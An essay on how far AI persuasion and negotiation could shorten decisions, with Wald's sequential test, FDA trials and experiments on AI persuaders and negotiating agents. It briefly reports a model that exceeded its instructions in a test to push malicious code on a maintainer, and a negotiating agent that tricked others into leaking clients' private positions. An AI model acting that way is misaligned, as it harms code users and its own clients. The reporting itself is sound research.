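*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* examines what happens when two people start with different beliefs. Neither expects good evidence to shift their own belief on average, but each expects it to move the other person towards their view. Suppose a company is 90% sure that its drug works, a regulator puts the chance at 30%, and a trial gives the wrong answer 5% of the time. The regulator expects its belief after the trial to average 30%, while the company expects the regulator's belief to average 77%. A confident applicant should therefore want a decisive trial soon, and might do better to spend money on that than on advocacy.

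### Wald's sequential test

*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) gives the standard method for determining how long a decider must wait for evidence. The decider looks at results one at a time and stops as soon as the evidence is convincing enough either way.

Suppose a treatment succeeds either 50% or 60% of the time, and the decider tolerates a 5% chance of error in each direction. The decider keeps a running number, starting at 1, that measures how much better the results fit 60% than 50%. Each success multiplies it by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and each failure by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. The decider accepts the treatment when the number reaches 0.95/0.05, or 19, and rejects it at 1/19. Seventeen successes in a row would be enough to accept it, but a treatment that works 60% of the time rarely produces such a run.

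Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* gives a formula for the average number of results needed. When the true rate is 60% and both error rates are α, it becomes

average number = (1 − 2α) ln((1 − α)/α) / (0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8)

A decision with a 5% error rate requires 2.65 units of evidence on average, and each result supplies an average of 0.0201. The decision therefore takes about 132 results on average, or about two and a half years at one result a week, whoever argues the case. If the true rate is 55%, halfway between the two possibilities, the average rises to about 213 results, or four years.

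| Chance of error each way | Average number of results (true rate 60%) | Time at one a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 224 | 4.3 years |
| 5% | 132 | 2.5 years |
| 10% | 87 | 1.7 years |
| 20% | 41 | 9.5 months |

A cleverer analysis of the same results would not reach a decision faster on average. Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that any test with error rates at least as low as those of Wald's sequential test needs at least as many results on average, whichever of the two rates being compared is the true one.

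A persuader might still change the decider's starting belief. Suppose the decider would otherwise start neutral and stop at 95% confidence either way, which gives the same test as before. Now suppose an AI raises the decider's starting belief in the treatment to 75% without offering evidence. If the treatment works 60% of the time, the average wait falls from 132 weeks to 87. If it works only 50% of the time, the average wait rises from 130 weeks to 153, because the decider needs more evidence to reject the treatment. The chance of wrongly accepting it also triples, to 16%.

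Presentation doesn't offer a shortcut either. Urgun and Whitmeyer (2025), in *Best Garbling is No Garbling*, model a sender who watches evidence arrive and decides how much to blur it and when to stop. No way of releasing the evidence produces a given spread of final beliefs in less time, on average, than showing everything as it comes. With full transparency, the average time is

(2/κ²) × (average of Ψ(final belief) − Ψ(starting belief)), where Ψ(p) = (2p − 1) ln(p/(1 − p))

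Here κ measures how strongly the evidence separates a good project from a bad one, relative to the noise. Moving from 50% confidence to either 5% or 95% takes an average time of 5.3/κ², so doubling κ cuts the time to a quarter. A larger effect shortens the test in the same way. Telling a 70% success rate from 50% takes about 32 results instead of 132. An AI that designed a better measurement or a better treatment could save most of the two and a half years.

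The starting belief also matters in a related model in *Keeping the Listener Engaged* (2020), where evidence takes time to produce and a decision takes longer if the listener starts out more uncertain. People are most tempted to rely on argument in such cases, but these are also the cases where it is least able to replace the evidence.

### Time spent reading and time spent waiting

AI already speeds up the reading involved in gathering evidence. In February 2025 the testing company Vals AI compared legal AI tools with lawyers on tasks such as answering questions about documents, and the tools were between six and eighty times as fast. In May 2025 a scientist at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reported that some review tasks that used to take three days now took minutes. These figures are for single tasks, and the FDA was promoting its own system, so they are weak evidence of how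 much sooner a whole review ends.

AI could probably save the most time in company purchases. Before buying a private company, a buyer commonly spends one to three months on due diligence, which means checking the company's contracts, accounts, taxes and lawsuits. Most of this evidence already exists in documents. Suppose due diligence takes eight weeks, and the buyer's lawyers spend five of them reading. If an AI makes the reading ten times as fast, the total falls to three and a half weeks.

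The buyer spends the remaining time getting information that isn't in the documents. An AI may find within an hour that the largest customer can cancel its contract if the company is sold, but the buyer then has to wait for the customer to say whether it will. Accountants may need to count the stock, and a laboratory may need to test soil from under the factory. Persuasion could help the customer decide sooner, but it couldn't speed up the soil test.

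A negotiator can sometimes make a check unnecessary by changing who bears the risk. Suppose the buyer fears a hidden $5 million tax bill, and an audit would take two months. A seller who knows that there is no such bill can promise to pay one if it turns up, at no expected cost. The same promise would cost a dishonest seller $5 million, so it is far more convincing than simply saying that there is no bill. The buyer has to be sure that the seller will still have the money, so the two sides often leave part of the price with a third party for a year or more.

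Faster review would save less time when a decision depends on clinical trials. The FDA tells patients to expect a phase 3 trial, the large trial that usually precedes approval, to last one to four years. It aims to review a standard new drug application within ten months of accepting the file. If a three-year trial precedes a ten-month review, an instant review would shorten the total by a little over a fifth. Some of the trial time depends on the body, since finding out whether a patient survives a year after starting treatment can take the full year.

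Persuasion can shorten a trial by enrolling patients faster. Suppose that each result in Wald's example appears 26 weeks after treatment. With one new patient a week, the average wait is about 158 weeks. If an AI persuaded enough hospitals and patients to join that ten started each week, the wait would be about 39 weeks, including the 26 weeks the treatment takes to show its effect. Faster enrollment could be one of the most useful things a superhuman persuader did for medicine, and it doesn't require changing the regulator's mind.

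Ecological surveys are harder to speed up because they have to be done at certain times of year or over several years. In England, surveyors look for great crested newts, a protected species, in ponds from about mid-March to mid-June, when the adults come to breed. A developer who decides in July to survey for newts has to wait about eight months, and hiring more surveyors won't help. Developers of offshore wind farms in Britain normally collect two years of seabird counts, since one year may be unusual. AI can identify birds in aerial photographs far faster than people can, but that shortens only the work after each flight.

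Better measurement helps somewhat. Surveyors can now test pond water for newt DNA instead of making repeated night visits with torches, but they still have to take the sample in spring or early summer. A change in the rules saved more time. In much of England, developers can now join a scheme that pays for new ponds elsewhere instead of doing their own newt surveys. Someone had to persuade officials that the scheme would protect newts as well as the surveys had, and the officials would have wanted evidence for that too.

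### When deciders ask for too much

The best objection to this is that decision-makers often demand more evidence than they need. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) explains why by splitting Wald's test between a company that pays for the research and a regulator that decides. Since the regulator gets the information without paying for it, it keeps asking for more even after it would be willing to approve. The company expects this and gives up too early on some good projects.

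A persuader could remove some of this excess without raising the error rates. If a regulator insists on fixing the number of patients in advance, the persuader could argue for Wald's method, which checks results as they arrive and stops once the evidence is strong enough. *The relative efficiency of sequential tests* (Doerks, Ekström and Wang, 2026) calculates that, at the same error rates, this saves an average of 41% if the decider wants to be right 80% of the time, 46% at 90% and 51% at 95%. In the example, the fixed test would need about 270 patients instead of 132. The saving in time is smaller when results appear long after treatment, and many trials already allow early stopping.

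Henry and Ottaviani find another change that would leave both the regulator and the company better off. If the regulator commits to a standard of evidence before the research starts, it does best to choose a lower one than it would otherwise apply, because this encourages the company to continue. A superhuman negotiator could seek such a commitment and would not have to deceive anyone to get it.

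Other reductions in evidence increase the risk of mistakes. In Wald's example, allowing a 10% error rate instead of 5% saves about 44 weeks but produces five more wrong decisions in every hundred. The change is worthwhile only if a wrong decision does less harm than 44/0.05 = 880 weeks of delay, or about 17 years. That may be true for a parking permit, but probably not for a drug that could cause birth defects.

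American drug regulation has recently moved in this direction. According to EyeWire's *FDA officially shifts to one trial standard for new drug approvals*, the FDA had typically wanted two successful trials since the 1960s, to guard against one succeeding by chance. In February 2026, FDA leaders Prasad and Makary (2026) announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that one main trial with supporting evidence would normally be enough. Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* that former senior officials raised concerns about how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

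Skipping the second trial saves years if companies would have run it after the first, but if they would have run both at the same time, it mainly saves money and reduces the number of patients needed. Many companies were not running a second trial anyway. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, examined new drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that, from 2017, the most common number of supporting studies was one.

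By the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of appearing to work in one trial, and about a 1 in 1,600 chance of appearing to work in both of two independent trials. Supporting evidence from laboratories or related drugs can partly make up for the lack of a second trial, but how much depends on its quality.

Regulators can also save time by accepting a faster measure than survival, such as tumour shrinkage, because a trial that measures tumours may finish years before one that counts deaths. This is already routine for cancer drugs. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a study that found most approvals for adult cancers over two decades were ordinary approvals that extended a drug to new uses on the basis of such substitute measures. However, some drugs shrink tumours without lengthening lives, and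 regulators then learn of the mistake only after patients have taken the drug.

Henry and Ottaviani also consider letting the company decide when the research stops. If research were free and instant, company control would lead to too many harmful approvals. When research is expensive enough or delay does enough harm, society can still benefit, because good products arrive sooner and companies abandon fewer of them. A persuader that could talk a regulator out of any further test would, in effect, give the company that control. American companies had much the same freedom until the 1930s, when a medicine containing a toxic solvent killed about 106 people and Congress required companies to submit safety data before selling a drug.

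## Experiments on how far AI can change minds

The theoretical limits on persuasion assume that the listener reasons correctly. Real listeners often don't, so only experiments can show how far an AI could sway them. In the largest experiments, people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chat with a persuader by text, and rate the statement again, while a control group chats about something unrelated. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average agreement afterwards, in percentage points.

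Until recently, AI was no more persuasive than people. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference between AI and human persuaders. Its search for studies ended in May 2025, and several of the studies tested single messages written by GPT-3, a model from 2020. Newer models do much better, especially in live conversation.

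### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against much stronger opponents in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The researchers, mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations. They recruited 6,923 listeners through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Kobi Hackenburg also led or co-led three other large studies of AI persuasion.

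In the first three experiments, persuaders argued for positions on ten British policy questions. Software randomly assigned each listener to an AI, a human or the control chat, and listeners did not know whether their partner was a person. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes and six exchanges. The AIs were ordinary versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, instructed to persuade people by giving them information.

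The weakest human persuaders were random online workers, and the next group were the best performers in a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten policy positions and had about eight paid hours to research them. The professional canvassers, who earned £140 an hour, had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. Every group except the random workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

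| Human persuaders | Their persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AIs' average effect in the first two experiments was 13.9 points, compared with an estimated 9.9 for the best individual human, a coached debater. The AIs led on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Human persuaders who relied on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts, so the humans' choice of style alone does not explain the gap.

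Of the listeners who opposed the persuader's position at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of human persuaders. Some of the listeners who switched sides probably started just below the midpoint of the scale, so a modest shift was enough to move them past it.

The fourth experiment measured donations of real money, though the stakes were small. The researchers gave each listener a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity over seven years. Compared with the control chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

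However, people's actions don't always change with their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points, but found no correlation between the AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour. An AI might therefore improve an official's opinion of a project without getting the official to sign off on it any sooner.

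### Speed and the number of claims

The AIs may have won partly because they wrote more. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds over each, while the AIs wrote 294 words in less than a second. In their second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AIs write about 55 words per message and take about 92 seconds over each. These AIs were as persuasive as the coached debaters, to within 1.7 points either way.

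Coaching the human debaters helped much less. They spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, which could have been chance.

The researchers think the number of claims explains most of the AIs' lead. The unrestricted AIs made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed ones made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. When the researchers slowed the AIs, listeners' ratings of the arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of feeling understood fell by about 7.

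But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. The debaters' 54% increase amounted to about 1.6 claims, so after coaching they still made only four or five per conversation, yet they were as persuasive as the slowed AIs, which made 12. Either the debaters chose better claims or they also persuaded people in some other way. The experiment also changed the length and speed of the AIs' messages together, so it can't show which mattered more.

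The listeners were poor at spotting falsehoods. False claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones, and listeners who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up. An official who can send a doubtful figure to a specialist is better able to catch a false claim than someone in a 14-minute chat.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, give another reason for caution about the claim count. They tested seven models from four companies on 19,145 people, using two American issues, and measured the share of people who supported a position rather than their average agreement. Telling the models to use facts and evidence raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points but lowered GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. Conversations with more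 named sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. Conversations that urged the listener to take some action were more persuasive, although the models may have suggested action because the listener was already being persuaded.

The same study compared AI with real campaign advertisements. A video of 30 to 60 seconds raised support by 13.5 points for letting illegal immigrants pay lower in-state college fees, and a conversation with an AI raised it by 20.3. An advertisement against a higher minimum wage moved opinion by 5.9 points and the AIs moved it by 13.6, but the advertisement figure comes from an earlier experiment because a technical fault in the later one left viewers with a blank page. A typical conversation ran to seven exchanges and more than 600 words from the AI, so much of the AI's advantage may come from having people's attention for longer than a short video does.

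### Model size, training and instructions

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) tested the main factors that could make AI much more persuasive. The study covered 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political positions.

| Change | Gain in persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
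| A newer version of GPT-4o, of the same size but with different later training | 3.5 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Picking the most promising of at least 12 draft replies (openly available models) | 2.3 |
| The same method applied to leading commercial models | 0.6 |
| Information about the listener | 0.4 |
| A conversation instead of a single 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |

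Adding computing power alone is an inefficient way to make models more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues put the effect of the leading models of early 2025 at 10.6 points. At 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, doubling that effect would take nearly seven such increases, or about 4.6 million times as much computing power. The later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant can achieve more. The two versions of GPT-4o came out only seven months apart, but they differed in persuasiveness by as much as the researchers would expect from 160 times as much computing power.

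The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which draft reply would change the listener's mind most. Using it to pick replies raised a model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, which matched the older GPT-4o. Training a model to imitate successful conversations made no detectable difference.

The researchers also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start. Such an AI would make about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30% would be inaccurate, compared with 16% for the average AI in the study. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model under pressure to supply more facts may run out of reliable ones. When the researchers told one model to use invented information, it became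 no more persuasive. Officials check what they read in a permit or drug application, so an AI that makes this many inaccurate claims might well lengthen the process.

With single messages, persuasiveness rises even less with model size. For *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 24 models write short messages on American policies and showed the messages to 25,982 people. The messages shifted readers' views by an average of 5.8 points. Their best-fitting curve implies that a model ten times the size of the largest they tested would add less than one point. The larger models seemed to do better mainly because they wrote coherently and kept to the subject, which the best of them already did every time.

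### Fading and repeated contact

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the listeners from the debater and canvasser experiments again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who replied, the AIs' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a second donation about four and a half months later.

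Most of the effect of a conversation with an AI seems to fade within weeks, while a small part lasts much longer. In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In the later study, about 14% of the AIs' effect remained after ten months, whereas almost nothing would have been left if it had kept fading at the rate found in the *Science* study. The comparison is rough because the models and issues differed.

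If an applicant's AI persuades a committee member in January, little of the effect may remain when the committee votes in September. The AI would do better to talk to the member in the last few days before the vote, or to have several conversations over the months. Nobody has yet shown whether the effects of repeated conversations on the same subject accumulate.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) found in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* that repetition can also work against the persuader. Quiz takers answered ten questions, each with two possible answers, while a partner tried to steer them towards one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human partners earned money when the quiz taker followed their advice. The partner had to argue for the wrong answer half the time on average.

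Quiz takers followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, 67.5% of the time and human persuaders 59.9% of the time. Claude's lead shrank by about one point with each question, from about 13 points at the start to about 4 by the tenth. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. Once quiz takers had confidently rejected one of its false arguments, they followed it 60.5% of the time instead of 72.6%. A similar experience with a human persuader made almost no difference. A second model, DeepSeek v3, had no clear overall lead over people.

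Planning consultants and drug companies deal with the same officials for years. If officials react as the quiz takers did, an AI that makes slightly misleading claims could lose its advantage within a few applications, while one that makes only accurate claims might keep most of it.

### Is there a ceiling?

An AI that shifts average agreement by 14 points in a conversation is still far from one that could talk any minister into anything. People who expect much larger effects can argue that the technology is young. The GPT-4 studies, in which AI only matched people, came just two years before AI beat world-champion debaters, and the models that beat them were general-purpose assistants given a page of instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues expect persuasiveness to keep rising in the near future. They also regard their method of picking replies as a lower bound, because it chose only among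 replies to one set of instructions.

Personalisation might add more than the 0.4 points found in the *Science* study. The models in that study had at most a listener's opening rating, a short explanation of it and nine facts such as age and party. An AI that had read every decision an official had written would have far more information about which arguments might work. It could also spend weeks on one person instead of a quarter of an hour, but no experiment has tried giving an AI that much information or time.

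How fast people read limits how quickly an AI can persuade them by supplying more information. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies and estimated that adults read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. Speech would not remove this limit, since *A Lingering Question Addressed* found that people read at about the same rate as they listen most efficiently. *Does reading speed matter?* reports that the fastest confirmed reading with comprehension is about 800 words a minute, under ideal laboratory conditions.

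The AIs that beat the debaters were already fairly close to the ordinary limit. They wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, which takes eight minutes to read. Someone who read for all 14 minutes could read about 3,300 words. That is enough for about 64 claims at the AIs' usual density, or about 114 at the higher density of the slowed AIs, compared with the 37 they made. Going from 12 claims to 37 added 4.2 points. If the effect keeps growing with the logarithm of the number of claims, filling all 14 minutes with reading would add another 2 to 4 points, for a total of 16 to 18. Adding 10 points would take about 540 claims and one to two hours of uninterrupted reading.

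This limits how much an AI can say, but not how well it chooses what to say. The coached debaters managed 9.7 points with four or five claims, so there may be a lot to gain from finding the few claims that matter to a particular listener. So far, better models have not clearly done this. The newer models that Chen and colleagues tested in November 2025 shifted opinions on the minimum wage by about 14 points, much as the older models had in August. The November test was harder, though, because it used only people who disagreed with the AI's position and had the AI argue on both sides of the issue.

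On these figures, better training and more computing power might raise the effect of one short conversation from about 14 points to about 20. The gains probably overlap, since several work by increasing the number of claims. No measurements so far suggest an effect of 50 points. An AI with unlimited access to one person over several months could conceivably do much more, but that is a guess, because nobody has run the experiment.

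*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), written for the research group Forethought, distinguishes three levels of persuasion, which are that of a typical professional, that of the best humans, such as Henry Kissinger in diplomacy, and superhuman persuasion above both. The AIs have beaten champions at one kind of text conversation, but this is weaker evidence about diplomacy, where the persuader may have known the other side for years and can offer something in return.

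### Officials and executives

The listeners in these experiments were volunteers paid to talk to strangers, and most had nothing to lose by changing their minds. The size of the effect could be very different for a planning officer or a finance director. The AIs' lead over human persuaders is more likely to hold for them, because the AIs and humans faced the same kinds of listener, and in the quiz Claude kept a lead even though listeners lost money by following bad advice.

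Expertise would probably reduce that lead. In the debater experiments, the lead was 7.0 points among listeners who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Most officials know more about their field than either group knew about British policy, and they can take a week to check a claim. They may also know and trust the human advocate, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an advantage over strangers may not extend to persuaders the audience already knows. It is a separate question how people react when they know the other side is an AI. Even an official whose mind has changed may lack the power to approve anything alone.

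Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AIs' success in experiments has not carried over to the outside world, and attributes this, in the subtitle of one version, to the fact that AIs "can't make you listen". Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also expects real influence to be harder to achieve than success in an experiment. Officials are easier targets than the public in this respect. Voters can close the chat window after ten seconds, but a permit officer has to read the application, so the applicant's AI can count on some attention.

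It may matter more that officials mostly base their decisions on documents. The debaters had to type every message live and could not copy and paste, but a law firm with three weeks to write a submission can include as many facts as an AI would. In the single-message study, where people wrote at their own pace, none of the 24 models was significantly more persuasive than the human writers. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. So far, though, the AIs' lead over expert humans has appeared in live exchanges, so it is more relevant to a hearing, a sales call or a round of questions than to a written submission.

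AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reports that during a cyber-security test in the summer of 2026, a model went beyond its instructions and tried to persuade a real person, the maintainer of an open-source program, to accept malicious code. A maintainer, like a permit officer, has the expertise and authority to refuse. However, a single incident can't show how often such attempts would succeed.

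None of the experiments measured how much sooner anyone reached a decision, but the claim counts allow a rough guess for live conversations. At four or five claims per conversation, a coached debater would need about eight conversations, or nearly two hours, to make the 37 claims that an AI makes in one. If only the number of claims mattered, the AI would make that part of the deliberation about eight times as fast. The speedup is probably smaller, because each of the debaters' claims persuaded people more, on average. For an application that takes months, the AI would save less than two hours of conversation, plus any time the parties would have spent arranging the other seven meetings.

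## Experiments on AI negotiators

Unlike persuasion experiments, which end with a changed opinion, negotiation experiments end with a deal or a failure, so researchers can count how many offers it took. AI could improve negotiations by reaching agreement more often, in fewer rounds or on better terms. Fewer rounds directly shorten the wait. Agreeing more often saves time if the parties would otherwise look for someone else to deal with. Better terms may save no time, since a negotiator often gets them by holding out longer.

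### A supply contract between two AIs

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between AI agents, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In their game, a seller can make a product for $30 a unit and a buyer can resell it for $60. They have to agree on a quantity and a total payment. The buyer knows whether demand will be high (around 80 units) or low (around 40), while the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. The agents take turns making offers, each with a message, and both get nothing if they haven't agreed after ten rounds.

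With these numbers, the best contract creates an expected profit of about $2,160 when demand is high and $960 when it is low. A buyer with high demand would like to hide it, because a seller who thinks there is little profit to share will ask for less. Each agent's profit also shrinks with delay, according to a discount factor like δ in Rubinstein's model. A factor of 0.9 cuts the profit by a tenth with each further round. Both agents know both factors.

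Liang and Xu calculated that fully rational negotiators would need 1.25 rounds on average. If the buyer makes the first offer, the offer reveals the buyer's demand and the seller accepts. If the seller goes first, a buyer with high demand accepts the offer. A buyer with low demand rejects it and makes a counter-offer, which the seller accepts in the second round. Three of the four cases therefore take one round and the fourth takes two.

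In 2,160 of the negotiations, each model bargained with a copy of itself under these rules. The agents agreed 98.9% of the time but took 2.98 rounds on average.

| Negotiators | Reached agreement | Average rounds | Share of possible profit | Share left after the cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest model from each company | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% |
| Middle models | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% |
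| Weakest models | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% |
| Rational benchmark | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% |

The strongest models wrote better contracts than the weakest, but they took longer, and the delay cancelled out the whole advantage.

The resale price was twice the cost of production, so both sides always knew that some deal was worth making. This makes the high rate of agreement less impressive. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem concerns parties who can't be sure that a worthwhile deal exists, so it doesn't explain the extra rounds. Because a worthwhile deal was always available, the game also can't show whether an AI would recognise a deal it should abandon.

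### Why stronger models took longer

Liang and Xu attribute the extra rounds to rough opening offers, but these can't be the main cause, because negotiations took 2.97 rounds when the buyer opened and 2.99 when the seller did, even though buyers made much more accurate opening offers. Sellers who went first proposed 60.5 units on average, about halfway between the 80 that suits a high-demand buyer and the 40 that suits a low-demand one. Buyers who went first proposed 77.8 units when demand was high and 41.6 when it was low. These offers nearly revealed the buyer's demand, yet agreement still took about two more rounds, presumably because the two sides were haggling over the payment.

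Haggling got the stronger models better deals, if one ignores the delay. They kept looking for a better contract when weaker models settled for a rough one, and they held out for a larger share. In another 480 negotiations, Liang and Xu paired GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini. As the seller, GPT-5.2 earned an average of $931 in 2.46 rounds, while GPT-5-mini earned $680 in 2.03 rounds. A client who cares mostly about money would choose GPT-5.2 despite the longer negotiations.

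Each average in the table covers only three models, so the averages don't establish that stronger models are generally slower. Google's strongest model took 3.31 rounds and its weakest took 2.45, while Alibaba's strongest took 3.75 and its weakest 2.48. But OpenAI's GPT-5.2 took 2.68 rounds, fewer than the 3.40 taken by the much older GPT-4o-mini. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

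When Liang and Xu let GPT-5.2 reason for longer before replying, it reached agreement in fewer rounds, with no significant change in the total profit or in how the two sides divided it. A superhuman negotiator might work out so much in advance that its first offer was nearly right, but to shorten the negotiation it would also have to prefer a quick deal to a slightly better one.

Conversation made little difference to speed. When Liang and Xu repeated the 2,160 negotiations with the agents exchanging only numbers, the average length rose from 2.98 rounds to 3.15, and the rate of agreement fell from 98.9% to 96.4%. These agents had little to argue about, because each knew everything except the buyer's demand. Talk might save more time in a real negotiation where the parties disagree about the facts.

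A more capable AI negotiator may save more time after the negotiation, when someone has to decide whether to trust the result. The weakest models accepted contracts that would lose money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, despite instructions not to. The middle models did so in 0.6% and the strongest in none. Two older models that don't reason before answering made nearly all of these mistakes. A company using such a model would need to check every contract, although software could check the expected profit in moments.

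### Instructed patience

A person who bargains for themselves has one level of patience, but a client who uses an AI agent has two to consider, which can differ. Liang and Xu use "economic patience" for how much the client actually loses from delay and "strategic patience" for the discount factor in the agent's instructions. Rounds between AI agents take seconds, so no real business loses 10% of a deal's value with each round. The client's real delay comes from the people who review and approve the deal.

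Instructions affected the number of rounds more than the choice between strong and weak models did. Agents took an average of 4.02 rounds when the instructions didn't mention that delay reduced profit. They took 3.39 when the instructions said that each round of delay multiplied both sides' profit by 0.9, and 2.63 when the factor was 0.4 for the buyer and 0.9 for the seller. Even 2.63 rounds was slow for the buyer, who would keep only 16% of its profit by settling in the third round.

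An impatient agent gets worse terms. Buyers with a discount factor of 0.4 (less patient) got 40% of the profit from sellers with 0.9, while buyers with 0.9 got 71% from sellers with 0.4. The agents still divided the profit more evenly than rational bargainers, who would have given the buyer about 13% in the first case and 91% in the second. Liang and Xu call patience the strongest influence on the division of profit. It accounts for 90% of the variation explained by the variables in their design, but those variables together explain only 15% of the total variation.

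Clients may therefore want to misstate how patient they are. Liang and Xu tested this by changing one agent's factor while keeping the other's at 0.9. When the seller's true factor was 0.9, all nine models did best on average with honest instructions. When it was 0.7, seven of the nine earned more if told it was 0.9. No single rule was best for buyers. When the buyer's true factor was 0.9, five of the nine models earned more if their instructions understated the client's patience.

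The other agent always learned the instructed factor and had no reason to doubt it, whereas a buyer would have reason to doubt a real supplier who claimed to be in no hurry. Liang and Xu also leave open what happens when both clients choose their instructions strategically. If both exaggerated their patience, their agents would probably negotiate for more rounds, but the extra rounds would add only seconds.

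An agent's aims can also determine whether skill speeds up a negotiation. In simulations reported in *An opponent model for agent-based shared decision-making via a genetic algorithm*, a simple type of agent took 8 rounds when the limit was 10 and 20 rounds when it was 30, much as people use the time available before a deadline. A collaborative agent that modelled its opponent took between 7 and 8 rounds whatever the limit, and both types always reached agreement. But a competitive version of the modelling agent took 25 rounds when the limit was 30, and apparently never reached agreement when it was 10.

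### Warmth, dominance and planning

The largest test of negotiating styles is a competition that Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and colleagues at MIT held online in February 2025. People from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI agents, which negotiated with one another more than 180,000 times. According to Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, the agents haggled over a chair, a rental contract and the terms of a job. The organisers scored them on the value they created jointly, the value they won for themselves, the impression they made and their efficiency.

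Warm agents reached deals more often and generally performed better, although many entrants had expected a ruthless agent to win. Dominant agents got more for themselves when they reached a deal, but they were also more likely to end in deadlock. Curhan thinks warm agents did better because they kept the other side talking, and that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives. Long conversations were more likely to fail, so an agent that talks at length is not necessarily getting closer to a deal.

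The overall winner planned before it made an offer. Its instructions were to work through its goals, possible trade-offs and concessions, and the other side's priorities. Human negotiators get the same advice, but an AI can follow it every time.

The organisers did not assign these styles at random. Someone who thought to make an agent warm may also have written better instructions in other ways, so warmth may explain only part of the agent's success. The agents also negotiated with other AI models, which may respond to warmth differently from people.

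Reaching deals more often can save a lot of time if failures are common. Suppose a company spends three weeks negotiating with each possible supplier and half of the negotiations fail. It needs two attempts on average, or six weeks, to reach a deal. If a warmer agent raised the success rate to 75%, the average would fall to four weeks. The same improvement would be impossible in Liang and Xu's game, where nearly every negotiation succeeded.

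One successful entrant tricked other agents into revealing private information. According to MIT Sloan, it asked them to reveal their position and told them to be as honest as possible because it would not see the answer. AI models follow instructions readily, and some agents complied. If an agent reveals the lowest price its client would accept, the other side no longer needs to wait or test it with offers. The negotiation would be faster, but the client would get worse terms, so companies have good reason to build agents that refuse such requests.

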